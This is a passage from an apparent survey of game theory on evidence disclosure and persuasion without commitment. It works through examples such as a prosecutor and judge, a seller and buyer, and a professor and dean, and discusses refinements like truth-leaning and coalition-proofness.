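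With finitely many states the sender may lose something, but the loss is small if every state is improbable. Suppose quality can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, each with probability 1/4, and the buyer still requires an average of 0.6. With commitment, the seller always sells the three better grades and sells the worthless one a third of the time. The average quality sold is then 0.6, and the seller's payoff is 5/6. Without commitment, either all sellers of worthless items make a sale or none do. If they all did, the average would be 0.5 and the buyer would refuse, so the seller's best equilibrium payoff is 3/4.

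The seller loses 1/12 because one grade would have to sell only part of the time. Titova and Zhang show that when there are two actions and the receiver's gain from the better one differs across states, the commitment solution needs randomness in at most one such borderline state. Leaving this state out lowers the sender's payoff by less than the state's prior probability. With a thousand equally likely grades, the loss would be below 0.001. The prosecutor's loss is large because innocence is a single state with probability 0.7.

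### Borrowing randomness from an irrelevant fact

The prosecutor could divide the innocent defendants if they differed in some provable way, even one unrelated to guilt. Suppose the police open files at an even rate throughout the year, for both guilty and innocent defendants. The judge does not know when a file was opened, but the prosecutor can prove the date. The prosecutor says, "The defendant is guilty, or the police opened the file by June 5," whenever that statement is true.

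June 5 is day 156 of the year, so this statement is true of all 30 guilty defendants and about 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge considers guilt slightly more likely than innocence and convicts. A prosecutor with an innocent defendant and a file from September cannot make the statement. A skeptical judge acquits after any other statement that leaves innocence possible. The conviction rate is therefore almost 60%, even though no prosecutor has committed to anything.

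This works only if the judge doesn't know the date. If the judge could see that a file was from March, the statement would be true whether or not the defendant was guilty, so the judge would learn nothing from it and acquit.

Titova and Zhang's version uses a label between 0 and 1 that neither player cares about. Each state gets a share of the labels equal to its prior probability, and the sender can send any set of labels that contains the true one. If innocent defendants have labels from 0 to 0.7 and guilty ones from 0.7 to 1, the message [0.4, 1] covers equal numbers of both and leads to conviction exactly 60% of the time. They prove (Theorem 3) that in this game, with finitely many states, an outcome no longer has to be deterministic to be an equilibrium outcome; it is one if and only if it is incentive-compatible and obedient.

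A test with a random result can serve the same purpose as a label. In informed information design, which Koessler and Skreta studied in 2023, the sender knows the state and then chooses an experiment whose result the receiver will see. A prosecutor who knows that the defendant is innocent can order a test that wrongly indicates guilt with probability 3/7. The test generates the random result, and the prosecutor can't run it again. Choosing an unusual test would make the judge suspect that the defendant is innocent.

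Titova and Zhang show that their game with labels has the same equilibrium outcomes as this model, provided that the receiver believes whatever a test proves. If the sender can use only inconclusive tests, the incentive-compatibility condition also no longer applies, because no sender can fully reveal the state. Every obedient outcome is then an equilibrium outcome, as Zapechelnyuk showed in 2023.

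### Three actions, and good sellers who would leave the group

When the receiver has three or more actions, incentive compatibility can prevent the sender from earning the commitment payoff, even with a continuum of states. Shishkin and colleagues show this with a buyer who purchases a product if its expected quality is at least 1/2 and also buys an extra if expected quality is at least 3/4. Quality is uniform between 0 and 1, and the seller earns 1 from the bundle and p from the product alone.

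| | Qualities that sell nothing | Qualities that sell the product alone | Qualities that sell the bundle | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0, with or without commitment | 0 to 1/2 | none | 1/2 to 1 | 0.5 |
| p = 0.5, with or without commitment | 0 to 1/4 | 5/16 to 11/16 | 1/4 to 5/16 and 11/16 to 1 | 0.5625 |
| p = 0.6, with commitment | 0 to 1/8 | 11/64 to 53/64 | 1/8 to 11/64 and 53/64 to 1 | 0.6125 |
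| p = 0.6, best equilibrium | 0 to 0.191 | 1/4 to 3/4 | 0.191 to 1/4 and 3/4 to 1 | 0.609 |

At p = 0.5, the best item in the middle group has quality 11/16. Revealing this quality would not persuade the buyer to add the extra, so the seller has no reason to reveal it, and the commitment solution is an equilibrium.

At p = 0.6, selling the product alone is more profitable, so a seller with commitment widens the middle group to include qualities between 3/4 and 53/64. Sellers with these items would rather prove their quality and sell the bundle, so the commitment solution is not an equilibrium. In the best equilibrium, the middle group stops at 3/4.

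The payoff is 0.6 times the length of the middle group plus the length of the bundle group. With commitment, these lengths are 42/64 = 0.65625 and 3/64 + 11/64 = 14/64 = 0.21875, so the payoff is 0.6 × 0.65625 + 0.21875 = 0.6125. In the best equilibrium, the lengths are 0.5 and about 0.309, so the payoff is about 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.309 = 0.609.

We can also calculate where commitment starts to matter. In each of these solutions, the product alone sells at an average quality of exactly 1/2, and any bundle sells at an average of exactly 3/4. If the average in a group were higher, the seller could add some worse items to it. Let y be the lowest quality that sells anything. The two averages then determine both groups. The middle group extends (1 − y)(1/2 − y) on either side of 1/2, and the seller's payoff is

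(1 − y)[p + 2(1 − p)y].

For p up to 2/3, this is highest at y = (2 − 3p)/(4 − 4p), which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for the three values of p in the table. Without commitment, the middle group cannot extend above 3/4, so y must be at least (3 − √5)/4, or about 0.191. The commitment solution meets this requirement when p is at most about 0.553.

Without commitment, the seller loses less than 1% of the payoff at p = 0.6, but the loss grows quickly as p rises. At p = 0.9, a seller with commitment would reveal nothing, sell the product alone every time and earn 0.9. Without commitment, sellers with quality above 3/4 would prove it to sell the bundle, and the seller would earn at most 0.759 in equilibrium.

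Shishkin and colleagues give a general condition under which the sender gains nothing from commitment. The sender's payoff must rise quickly enough from each action to the next, relative to the increase in the expected state that the next action requires. If there are three actions, the worst gives the sender a payoff of 0, and the prior density never falls as the state rises, it is enough that the best action's payoff is more than twice the middle one's. In the example, this guarantees the commitment payoff for any p below 0.5.

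When incentive compatibility limits the sender, the sender can do worse with a receiver who is easier to persuade. Suppose that p is 0.95 and the buyer's threshold for accepting the bundle falls from an expected quality of 0.75 to 0.7. More sellers can now sell the bundle, but those with qualities between 0.7 and 0.75 will no longer stay in the middle group, so that group can include fewer poor items. The seller's best equilibrium payoff falls from about 0.784 to 0.78. Shishkin and colleagues find the same effect for an expert who advises a voter on a bill, an amended version of it and the status quo. The expert may do worse if the voter becomes more favorable to the original bill, even though the expert wants that version.

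### Why the best groups have gaps

In the table, the group that sells the bundle often combines very good items with rather poor ones and leaves out those in between, because the middling items are more useful elsewhere.

Items with quality above 3/4 have an average of 7/8, so the seller can add some worse items and still sell the bundle. If p is large enough for sales of the product alone to matter, it is better to add poorer items that would otherwise sell nothing and keep the items between 1/2 and 3/4 to raise the average of the middle group. If the seller added those items to the bundle group instead, the remaining items would all be below 1/2, and none of them could sell even the product alone.

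Shishkin and colleagues call such an arrangement laminar. Each action has its own group of states, and a group may have gaps, but only groups that lead to lower actions can fill them. The bundle group can therefore surround the middle group, but not the other way round. They show that laminar equilibria can give the sender every expected payoff possible in equilibrium, from the full-disclosure payoff up to the best one.

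The reason is that a group without gaps has a lower maximum than a group with gaps that has the same size and average. Suppose the middle group runs from 1/4 to 3/4, and the seller swaps some of its items with the bundle group so that it now covers qualities from 0.2 to 0.45 and from 0.55 to 0.8. Both groups keep the same size and average, so a seller with commitment would earn the same as before. But the middle group now includes items with qualities between 0.75 and 0.8, and the seller of such an item would rather prove its quality and sell the bundle.

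Closing the gaps in a lower group thus removes temptations for the sender to reveal the state, and it doesn't change what the receiver is willing to do. In the sender's best laminar equilibrium, the highest of three actions needs at most two intervals of states, and the highest of four needs at most three.

The commitment solution has an even simpler form, called bi-pooling, in which a group can surround at most one other group. Many different groupings may give the sender the commitment payoff, but Shishkin and colleagues show that checking the bi-pooling version is enough. If there is a state that the sender would gain by revealing in that version, no other grouping that leads to the same estimates is an equilibrium either.

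### Senders who never gain by revealing the state

So far, the sender's preferences have not depended on the state, and the receiver has had only a few actions. Ali and colleagues drop both assumptions and study senders for whom full disclosure is the worst outcome. One example is a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much she values a good. Ali and colleagues write in a later abstract that the receiver in such settings can adjust the terms of trade to extract the sender's surplus.

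One of their examples is a negotiation over policy. A proposer suggests a policy, represented by a number, and a legislator can veto it and keep the status quo of 0. The proposer wants the number to be as high as possible. The legislator wants it to be as close as possible to an ideal point that only she knows. If her ideal point is 0.4, she will accept any policy up to 0.8, which is as far from 0.4 as the status quo is. If she proves that her ideal point is 0.4, the proposer will suggest 0.8 and she gains nothing.

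Suppose that ideal points are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and both players' payoffs are linear. If the legislator always stays silent, the proposer suggests 1, and the legislator accepts if her ideal point is at least 1/2. The resulting policy is 1/2 on average, and it is on average 1/4 closer to her ideal point than the status quo is.

Now suppose she says whether her ideal point is between 1/2 and 1, between 1/4 and 1/2, between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on. The proposer's best response is to suggest twice the lower end of the range, which she always accepts. The average policy rises to 2/3 and her average gain to 1/3, so both do better than when she stays silent. This is an equilibrium if the proposer responds to any other message by assuming the highest ideal point it allows and suggesting twice that number, because she would then veto the policy or be indifferent to it.

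Their main theorem covers many more arrangements than this one. It says that any pair of expected payoffs, one for the sender and one for the receiver, that information design can achieve is also arbitrarily close to the payoffs of some equilibrium of the disclosure game. It has three assumptions:

- The sender never strictly gains by revealing the state, whatever the receiver would otherwise believe.
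- Every message has a worst-case state, which no other sender of the message would gain by being taken for.
- The prior is continuous, and the receiver's best payoff changes continuously with the receiver's beliefs. Near every belief there must also be another one at which all the receiver's best actions are close to the action that the theorist wants to preserve.

The proof has two steps. In the first, Ali and colleagues take any division of the states into finitely many groups that overlap only with probability zero, and let the sender announce the group. After any other message, the receiver assumes the worst-case state. The sender therefore gains no more from an unexpected message than from revealing the truth, and no more from revealing the truth than from announcing the group, so every such division is an equilibrium.

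In the second step, Ali and colleagues approximate an arbitrary experiment by such a division. For example, if an experiment sends 30% of the senders in every state to group A and 70% to group B, they can cut the range of states into a thousand short intervals and assign the first 30% of each to A and the rest to B. The receiver's beliefs after each announcement are then almost the same as in the experiment. But if the receiver was indifferent between two actions, even a tiny change in belief could change the choice. They therefore first adjust the experiment slightly, so that all of the receiver's best actions are close to the intended one.

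This proof does not require knowing what information design can achieve. The theorem applies to the policy example, even though nobody had worked out what information design can achieve there when Ali and colleagues wrote in 2024. They compare the theorem with Matthews's 1989 finding that cheap talk in this kind of negotiation can divide legislators into at most two groups.

The theorem also holds for finitely many states if each is improbable enough. With two states it can fail for the same reason as in the prosecutor's case.

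#### What goes wrong without each assumption

Ali and colleagues give a counterexample for each assumption. Without the first assumption, unraveling returns, as it does for the sender whose payoff is √a. Every equilibrium then has full disclosure, although the sender would earn more on average by committing to reveal nothing.

To show why the second assumption matters, they let the state be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and give the receiver two actions. The receiver prefers action 1 in states below 1/2 and action 2 in states above it. The sender always gets 1/2 from action 2, but action 1 gives the sender 0 in the low states and 1 in the high ones. Senders in low states therefore want to pass for those in high states and vice versa, like the employees who want each other's jobs. However the receiver responds to silence, at least one of the two groups gains by staying silent. Information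 design can achieve full disclosure, but no equilibrium comes close to the payoffs that full disclosure would give.

The third assumption fails when an action that matters to the sender is best for the receiver at only one exact belief. Take the centrist politician who can prove which of two challengers is better. Suppose the voter gets 0.5 from reelecting him, 1 from electing the better challenger and 0 from electing the other. The voter is willing to reelect him only if she believes the two challengers are equally likely to be better. Let the left-wing challenger be better with probability 0.6.

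With commitment, the politician could reveal this a third of the time when it is true and otherwise stay silent. Silence would then leave the two challengers equally likely, and he could win 80% of the time. Without commitment, he would never reveal it, because he would lose if he did. Silence would then leave the odds at 60 to 40, and the voter would choose the left-wing challenger, so the politician's payoff is 0 in every equilibrium.

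Ali and colleagues say that their two-state example extends to a continuum of states. If so, the size of the two states alone does not explain this failure. Dividing the states more finely brings the receiver's belief closer to the required one, but the receiver still chooses a different action unless the two beliefs match exactly.

### Senders who have yet to learn the state

A prosecutor who orders tests before knowing whether the defendant is guilty can use the results as a source of randomness. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that such a sender can earn the commitment payoff if the receiver sees which experiment the sender chose and the sender can prove the result. *Covert learning and disclosure* finds that this can hold even when the choice of experiment is secret. Its model has two states, and the sender always wants the receiver to think the good one is more likely. If the sender can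 prove exactly what the experiment showed, every equilibrium gives the sender the commitment payoff. The sender reveals everything they have learned and influences the receiver only by choosing what to learn.

It is enough that for every finding there is a message that no sender with a worse finding could send, even if that message does not prove the finding exactly. Suppose that the good state has a prior probability of 1/3, and that the sender earns 1 if the receiver thinks its probability is at least 2/5 and 3 if it is at least 4/5. With commitment, the sender would choose a test that has a 5/12 chance of raising the probability to 4/5 and otherwise lowers it to 0, which earns 5/4 on average.

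Now suppose the sender can prove only that the probability is at least 1/2. A sender who was supposed to use that test could secretly choose a weaker one, which gives good news more often, and make the same claim. The receiver expects this and takes "at least 1/2" to mean exactly 1/2. The sender's best option is then to reach 1/2 with probability 2/3, for a payoff of 2/3.

A sender might also run several tests and show only the best result. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, find that this need not reduce the sender's payoff, even if the receiver does not know how many tests the sender could run. If the sender's preferences do not depend on the state, the payoff is not reduced as long as the sender can always run at least one test. The sender uses a stricter test, and the receiver allows for hidden results.

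Suppose the prosecutor can run either one test or two, with equal probability, and the judge never learns which. The prosecutor uses a test that always indicates guilt if the defendant is guilty and does so 32% of the time otherwise, and shows the judge any result that indicates guilt. The probability that an innocent defendant gets such a result is 32% with one test and about 54% with two, which averages to 3/7. If the judge assumed there was only one test, the result would make guilt about 57% likely. A judge who allows for a hidden second test puts the probability at 50% and still convicts, so the overall conviction rate is again 60%.

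In its basic form, this result lets the receiver believe anything after an unexpected disclosure, even that a defendant is innocent when the evidence proves guilt. When Arieli and Stewart require beliefs to be consistent with the evidence, they need a further condition. For any evidence the sender discloses, the receiver must have a reasonable response that leaves the sender no better off than the commitment solution does. If the evidence proves a single state, this condition is the same as Titova and Zhang's incentive compatibility. The prosecutor's solution meets it because the judge already convicts every guilty defendant.

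In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who commits to a public experiment and can then run more in private. They show that the sender can't earn the commitment payoff if the receiver is uncertain enough about how many private experiments are possible and the sender could gain by disclosing the private results selectively.

When p = 0.9, the seller's best plan is to provide no information and sell the product alone every time, at an average quality of exactly 1/2. But a seller who can secretly test an item will do so, and will show the result if it proves quality is above 3/4. The items sold without a test result then average less than 1/2 in quality, so the buyer stops buying them.

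## Which equilibrium to expect

In the running example, the seller can earn anything from 0.4 to 0.8 in equilibrium, because the truth requirement only partly determines what the buyer believes. After an unexpected message, the buyer must believe that the true quality is in the stated set, but may hold any belief about where in the set it lies.

Some equilibria depend on implausible beliefs. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, describes a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to investors. The manager can show investors the trading record from any date onward, and investors do not know when trading began. In one equilibrium, the manager never shows anything, because investors would assume that any returns shown, however high, came at the end of a long and mostly bad record.

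Game theorists use extra conditions, called refinements, to rule out such equilibria. The standard ones for signaling games compare how much different senders would gain from an unexpected message, so they help little when every sender wants the same thing. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes equilibria in which people disclose only one kind of favorable signal and hide the rest, and reports that no standard refinement is known to rule them out.

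### Truth-leaning

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry 2016, published in 2017) proposes a refinement designed for disclosure. In one of its examples, a professor negotiates a salary with a dean, who wants to pay exactly what the professor is worth. The professor may have an acceptance letter for one paper, a rejection letter for another, both or neither, and can show the dean any of the letters he has.

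| The professor's letters | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60 |
| Acceptance only | 20% | 102 |
| Rejection only | 25% | 30 |
| Both | 5% | 42 |

In the sensible equilibrium, every professor with an acceptance shows it and nothing else. The dean pays these professors 90, their average value, and pays 50 to those who show nothing.

In another equilibrium, nobody shows anything and everyone gets the overall average of 60. A professor with only an acceptance stays silent because the dean, if shown the acceptance alone, would suspect a hidden rejection. The dean would pay no more than 60 only if he or she thought a hidden rejection was at least 70% likely, even though professors with only an acceptance are four times as common as those with both letters. This is a sequential equilibrium, so the concept Milgrom used to eliminate unnatural equilibria does not rule it out.

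A truth-leaning equilibrium must meet two further conditions:

- A sender who can do no better than to tell the whole truth tells it.
- The receiver takes any unexpected message to be the whole truth.

Under the second condition, a dean who unexpectedly sees an acceptance concludes that the professor has no other letter and pays 102. Professors with an acceptance would then show it, so it is no longer an equilibrium for all professors to stay silent.

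Hart and colleagues derive the two conditions from small changes to the game. They give the sender a tiny bonus for telling the whole truth and a tiny probability of telling it whatever the sender intends, perhaps because someone attaches a document by mistake. They then let both shrink to zero.

A milder rule would have the receiver average over all the senders who could have sent the unexpected message, weighted by their prior probabilities. The dean would then pay 90 for an unexpected acceptance, which is also enough to end the silence. But Hart and colleagues show that this rule can fail. Suppose four equally likely senders are worth 0, 3, 10 and 11. The sender worth 3 has no evidence, those worth 10 and 11 each have a different certificate, and the one worth 0 has both. If all are silent, each gets 6. Under the milder rule, a sender would get (0 + 10)/2 = 5 for showing the first certificate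 and (0 + 11)/2 = 5.5 for showing the second, so nobody shows either. Under truth-leaning, a sender would get 10 for the first and 11 for the second, so the silence would end.

### Whether the receiver gains by committing

Hart and colleagues' main result is that every truth-leaning equilibrium has the same outcome, which is also the best one the receiver could achieve by announcing a binding response to each message before the sender speaks. The theorem covers games in which the sender always wants a higher number, the receiver chooses that number, and the receiver's expected payoff has a single peak whatever the receiver believes. The sender in these games can present all of their evidence or imitate any sender who has less.

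The dean's problem shows why. To get a professor with only a rejection to reveal it, the dean would have to pay him at least as much as a professor who shows nothing. A professor with only a rejection is worth 30 and one with no letters is worth 60, so paying the former more than the latter would move both salaries further from what the professors are worth. The dean therefore does best to pay both their average value of 50, which is also what he pays without commitment.

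The equilibrium to expect depends on the receiver's payoff. Ben-Porath and colleagues compare two payoff functions in a game with states 1 to 1000. State 1000 has probability 2/1001, and every other state has probability 1/1001. The sender wants the receiver to choose as high a number as possible. The sender can prove the exact state or stay silent, except in state 1000, where the sender cannot prove anything.

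Suppose first that the receiver earns 1 for naming the exact state and 0 otherwise. Without commitment, state 1000 is always the most likely state after silence, because it has the highest prior probability and the sender must stay silent in that state. The receiver therefore answers silence with 1000. No sender can get a higher number, so every sender stays silent, and the receiver is right with probability 2/1001. If the receiver could commit to answering silence with 0, every sender with proof would show it, and the receiver would be right with probability 999/1001.

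Now suppose that the receiver wants to minimize the squared error. The same promise would still bring out all the proof, but the receiver would pay heavily for it in state 1000, where answering 0 is a huge mistake. Answering silence with 1 instead of 0 reduces this mistake and costs nothing, because a sender in state 1 gets 1 with or without proof. Raising the answer to 2 means that the sender in state 1 will also stay silent and the receiver will be off by 1, but the improvement in state 1000 is worth more. The receiver can continue in this way until the answer is 61.76, as Lipman calculates. At that point, senders in states 1 to 61 and in state 1000 are silent, and their average state is

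(1 + 2 + … + 61 + 2 × 1000) ÷ 63 = 3891 ÷ 63 ≈ 61.76.

A receiver who had promised nothing would also answer silence with this average, so the receiver gains nothing from commitment. With the first payoff function, the receiver has no reason to raise the answer gradually, because when the state is 1000, an answer of 61.76 is as bad as an answer of 0.

#### A general condition

Glazer and Rubinstein found in 2004 and 2006 that commitment has no value to a receiver who can only accept or reject, even if the evidence is not normal. Sher extended this in 2011 to receivers with more actions and a concave payoff. Ben-Porath and colleagues unify these results with a single condition. The receiver must have an optimal plan under commitment such that, if the sender has several best replies to it, the receiver earns the same from all of them. Lipman sketches the proof for games with finitely many strategies:

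1. Call the receiver's optimal plan P and its payoff V. Consider a restricted game in which the sender can use only best replies to P, and take an equilibrium of it, in which the sender plays S and the receiver plays Q.
2. If P is also a best reply to S, then P and S are an equilibrium of the original game, and the receiver earns V without commitment.
3. If not, Q earns the receiver more than P does against S. Suppose the receiver commits to using P almost always and Q with a tiny probability. S is still a best reply, because it is best against P and, among the replies that are best against P, it is also best against Q.
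4. The receiver would then earn more than V, which is impossible because V is the most that commitment can achieve.

The condition holds whenever there are two actions and no sender is indifferent between them. It also holds if some optimal plan uses no lotteries and each sender's payoff strictly rises or strictly falls with the action. The guessing game with states 1 to 1000 does not satisfy this, because a lottery improves on the plan described above. The receiver could answer silence with 1000 with probability 1/2,000 and with 0 otherwise. Silence would then give the sender an expected payoff of only 0.5, so senders would still disclose all their proof, and the receiver would occasionally guess state 1000 correctly.

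Commitment can become valuable again if the sender's preferences depend on the state. In another example from Hart and colleagues, a professor with no letters is worth 60 and wants the highest salary he can get. A professor with a rejection is worth 30 and wants a salary close to 50, because a higher one would bring extra duties. The two types are equally likely. Without commitment, both stay silent and get 45. If the dean commits to paying 30 for a rejection and 75 for silence, the professor with a rejection reveals it, since 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean then pays that professor correctly and overpays the other by 15, whereas without commitment both salaries are off by 15. This works only with commitment, because once the professor stays silent, the dean would rather pay 60.

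Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, show that commitment is also unnecessary in a class of problems with several senders, such as a dean deciding which department gets a new post. They allow each sender's preferences to reverse from one state to another, but not to change in other ways. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, shows that commitment can help when preferences change in other ways. In his example, senders in both states rank three actions in the same order but differ in their attitudes to risk. A receiver with commitment can separate them by offering a safe middle action to those who present evidence and a gamble to everyone else.

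Hart and colleagues apply their theorem to the right to remain silent. Courts in the United States may not hold a defendant's silence against them, which amounts to a commitment to draw no inference of guilt from it. In the model, such a commitment can only make verdicts less accurate, so Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be free to draw that inference. The model leaves out other reasons for the rule, such as protecting suspects from pressure to confess.

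Even if one equilibrium is as good for the receiver as commitment, people may not play it. Hart and colleagues make this point about the results of Glazer and Rubinstein and of Sher, whose games can also have equilibria that are worse for the receiver. Truth-leaning gives a reason to expect the equilibrium that is as good as commitment.

### Ties when the receiver has few actions

Truth-leaning works less well if the receiver cannot fine-tune the response. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, gives an example with no truth-leaning equilibrium. An aircraft manufacturer's new design is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is bad, there is a 2/3 probability that the manufacturer has evidence of a fault, which it can show or hide. The regulator approves the design only if it is at least 2/3 likely to be good.

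If the manufacturer always revealed faults, a design with no reported faults would be good with probability 3/4. The regulator would approve it, so the manufacturer would hide any faults. If the manufacturer always hid them, the probability would be 1/2 and the regulator would reject every design. But then the manufacturer would lose nothing by revealing a fault, so under truth-leaning it would have to reveal it.

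Jiang also shows that the two conditions no longer match the reasoning that motivated them. If the manufacturer gets a tiny bonus for honesty, it hides a fault a quarter of the time, which leaves the regulator indifferent. If it is instead slightly unsure of the regulator's standard, it always hides the fault, because silence might lead to approval. Jiang builds a second refinement on this kind of uncertainty and proves that the resulting equilibrium, which he calls purifiable, always exists.

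In the running example, truth-leaning leads to full disclosure. A seller with quality 0.9 can make the sale by saying "exactly 0.9", so truth-leaning requires that message even if "at least 0.2" would work equally well. Once all sellers above 0.6 state their exact quality, nobody else can sell. The seller's average payoff falls from 0.8 in the best equilibrium to 0.4, only because these sellers break a tie in favor of the exact truth.

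Slight uncertainty about the buyer gives these sellers a reason to disclose. Suppose the buyer's threshold is normally distributed around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Every increase in expected quality now makes a sale a little more likely, so unraveling starts again. But the incentive can be very weak. If all sellers with quality of at least 0.25 say only that, the buyer expects a quality of 0.625 and buys 99.4% of the time. A seller with quality 1 could gain only 0.6 percentage points by proving it, and even a small cost of proof would outweigh that. Which equilibrium to expect therefore depends on whether sellers worry more about the buyer's threshold or the cost of proof.

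### Announcements by a group of senders

Gieczewski and Titova object to choosing equilibria on the receiver's behalf. They ask instead whether some group of senders, meaning the same person in different states, could break an equilibrium by announcing a joint change of plan. The announcement has to make sense to a receiver who does not know which of them is speaking. Their model allows any evidence structure but assumes the sender's preferences do not depend on the state.

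In the version of the centrist politician example where the voter gets 1 from the better challenger and 0.9 from reelecting the politician, there is an equilibrium where he reveals which challenger is better and loses. In that equilibrium, the voter must respond to silence by believing that one particular challenger is at least 90% likely to be better, even though the politician has the same reason to be silent whichever challenger is better.

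He could therefore announce that he will reveal nothing in either state and that the voter should keep her prior. If she believes him, she considers the challengers equally likely to be better and reelects him. He gains in both states, so the announcement is credible and rules out the revealing equilibrium, leaving only the one with silence. The voter gets 0.9 instead of 1, but to get more she would have to infer something from silence that she has no grounds for.

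An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group of senders can announce a new plan that meets the following conditions. The plan must give every member the same payoff, and that payoff must be higher than what each member gets now. Any sender outside the group who would also gain from that payoff must be unable to send the group's messages. The receiver must also correctly infer that the announcement comes from exactly this group.

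#### Proving quality while hiding an irrelevant trait

Coalition-proofness does not simply favor the sender. In another example from Gieczewski and Titova, quality is high or low, and the sender also has an irrelevant trait, A or B. All four combinations are equally likely, and the sender can send any true set. The sender's payoff is

√(probability of high quality) − 8 × (probability of A − 1/2)².

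The sender therefore wants to seem high-quality but loses if the receiver learns anything about the trait. Full disclosure is an equilibrium, and it gives the sender −1 when quality is high and −2 when it is low. Complete silence is the sender's best equilibrium on average and gives the sender √0.5, or about 0.71, in every state.

High-quality senders could do better by saying "high quality, A or B". They would stay silent only if the receiver responded to this message by becoming at least 69% sure of one of the traits, although the message favors neither. High-quality senders can announce that they will all send it, whichever trait they have. The receiver then learns nothing about the trait, and these senders earn 1. Low-quality senders cannot send this message, so they earn 0. The average payoff falls from 0.71 to 0.5, but a sender who already knows that quality is high has no reason to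 consider the average.

The outcome is the same as if the trait did not exist. Both other equilibria depend on the receiver drawing conclusions about the trait that are bad for the sender.

#### Neologism-proofness

The idea comes from Farrell's 1993 work on cheap talk. A neologism is an unused message with a proposed meaning, and an equilibrium is neologism-proof if no such message would be credible. Gieczewski and Titova allow a group of senders to use several messages at once, randomize between them and reuse messages already sent in the equilibrium.

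*Random Disclosure Costs* applies neologism-proofness to sellers who must pay for proof. If there are several equilibria, only the one with the highest price for silence, and therefore the least disclosure, can be neologism-proof. For example, when proof costs $6, the market for boxes of apples has one equilibrium in which silent sellers get $10 and another in which they get $15. In the first, sellers with 20 apples pay for proof and keep $14. They and the sellers with 10 apples could propose that silence mean "10 or 20". Both would then get $15, while sellers with 30 apples would still prefer to pay for proof and keep $24. The proposal is therefore credible, so the first equilibrium is not neologism-proof.

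### Building the equilibrium from the top

Gieczewski and Titova show that coalition-proof equilibria are exactly those that a "greedy" procedure produces:

1. Among all senders, find a group that can earn the highest possible common payoff using messages that nobody outside the group can send.
2. Remove this group and repeat the search among the remaining senders. From now on, only they need to be unable to send the new group's messages.
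3. Continue until nobody is left. No group may earn more than the one before it, or less than any remaining sender could guarantee against a skeptical receiver.

When proof is free, the procedure first picks the sellers with 30 apples, then those with 20 and then those with 10, which is unraveling. In the example with the irrelevant trait, it picks the high-quality senders and then the low-quality ones.

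The procedure can leave several equilibria. In the running example, the highest payoff is a certain sale, and many groups of sellers can earn it. Suppose only sellers with quality of at least 0.6 make a sale. Those with quality between 0.5 and 0.6 might announce "at least 0.5", but the better sellers would gain nothing by joining them, so the buyer would correctly conclude that quality is below 0.6 and refuse to buy. Full disclosure and the seller's best equilibrium are therefore both coalition-proof.

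The procedure can also fail. In an example with three equally likely senders, the first has documents a and b, the second has only a, and the third has only b. Each must show one document. If the receiver expects the first sender to show a, the payoff is 0.5 from showing a and 0.9 from showing b, so the first sender would switch to b. In the only equilibrium, the first sender shows b, and the payoff is 0.4 from showing b and 0 from showing a. The first two senders can break this equilibrium by announcing that both will show a, for a payoff of 0.5 each, so no coalition-proof equilibrium exists. Coalition-proofness seems too strict here, because the announced plan would not last either. Once the receiver believed it, the first sender would switch to b.

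Gieczewski and Titova prove that a coalition-proof equilibrium exists under any of several conditions:

- There are only two possible senders, as in the aircraft example, where no truth-leaning equilibrium exists.
- The sender's payoff is a single-valued function of the receiver's belief, and mixing two beliefs always gives a payoff between the payoffs from each. They call this betweenness.
- For any two messages there is a third that means "one or the other", and each message has enough copies with the same meaning for senders to add cheap talk. When messages are sets of states, only the copies need to be added.
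- Any group could also arrange to earn less without changing its members.

#### The tent

Titova and Zhang extend their model by also giving the sender a provable but irrelevant label. A group can then include any fraction of the senders in each state, and the sender's average payoff under the greedy procedure has a simple shape.

Suppose there are two states, and the sender earns 1 if the receiver considers them equally likely, 0.9 if the odds are three to one, and 0 if the receiver knows the state. Let p be the prior probability of the more likely state. All senders in the less likely state, a fraction 1 − p of the total, form a group with an equal number from the other state and earn 1. The remaining senders are all in the more likely state, so the receiver knows the state and they earn 0. The average payoff is

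2(1 − p) × 1 + (2p − 1) × 0 = 2(1 − p).

This quantity rises linearly from 0 to 1 as p goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls linearly back to 0 as p goes from 1/2 to 1. Gieczewski and Titova call the graph a tent. With three states, the graph consists of six flat triangles that meet at the peak.

The tent never rises above the sender's commitment payoff, but it can fall below what the sender would earn by saying nothing. At p = 0.75, the sender would earn 0.9 in both states by staying silent, while the tent gives 0.5. Gieczewski and Titova explain that there is no "loyalty" between senders in different states. Those who can form a better group do so, even though the others lose more than the group gains.

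### Where the two approaches agree

In the evidence games that Hart and colleagues study, every truth-leaning equilibrium is also coalition-proof. If no two groups of senders would earn the same payoff by pooling, the two refinements select the same groups and payoffs. The receiver then gets its best outcome even when senders can make joint announcements.

The example of the professor and the dean shows how the two arguments differ. Suppose every professor stays silent and is paid 60. Under truth-leaning, a dean who unexpectedly sees an acceptance assumes that the professor has no rejection and pays 102. Under coalition-proofness, the professors who have an acceptance, with or without a rejection, announce that they will all show it, and the dean believes them and pays their average value, 90. Both arguments rule out this silence and lead to salaries of 90 and 50.

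The two agree because of betweenness. In an evidence game, a pooled group's payoff never exceeds the highest payoff that some part of the group would get separately, so senders cannot all gain by pooling. The politician wins when the voter is unsure and loses when she knows which challenger is better, so he gains by pooling whichever challenger that is. In his case, a joint announcement therefore breaks the receiver's best equilibrium.

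## When not every truth can be proved

In the example of the professor and the dean, a professor with no letters earns too little because he cannot prove that he isn't hiding a rejection. The basic model avoids this problem by letting a sender prove any true statement, including "I have nothing to hide". Economists have relaxed this assumption mainly by supposing that the sender may have no evidence, that proof may cost money, or that the sender may have more evidence than the receiver can look at.

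To compare the first two, suppose that quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the price of an item equals its expected quality. If sellers could prove everything for free, each would receive a price equal to its item's quality.

### Senders who may have no evidence

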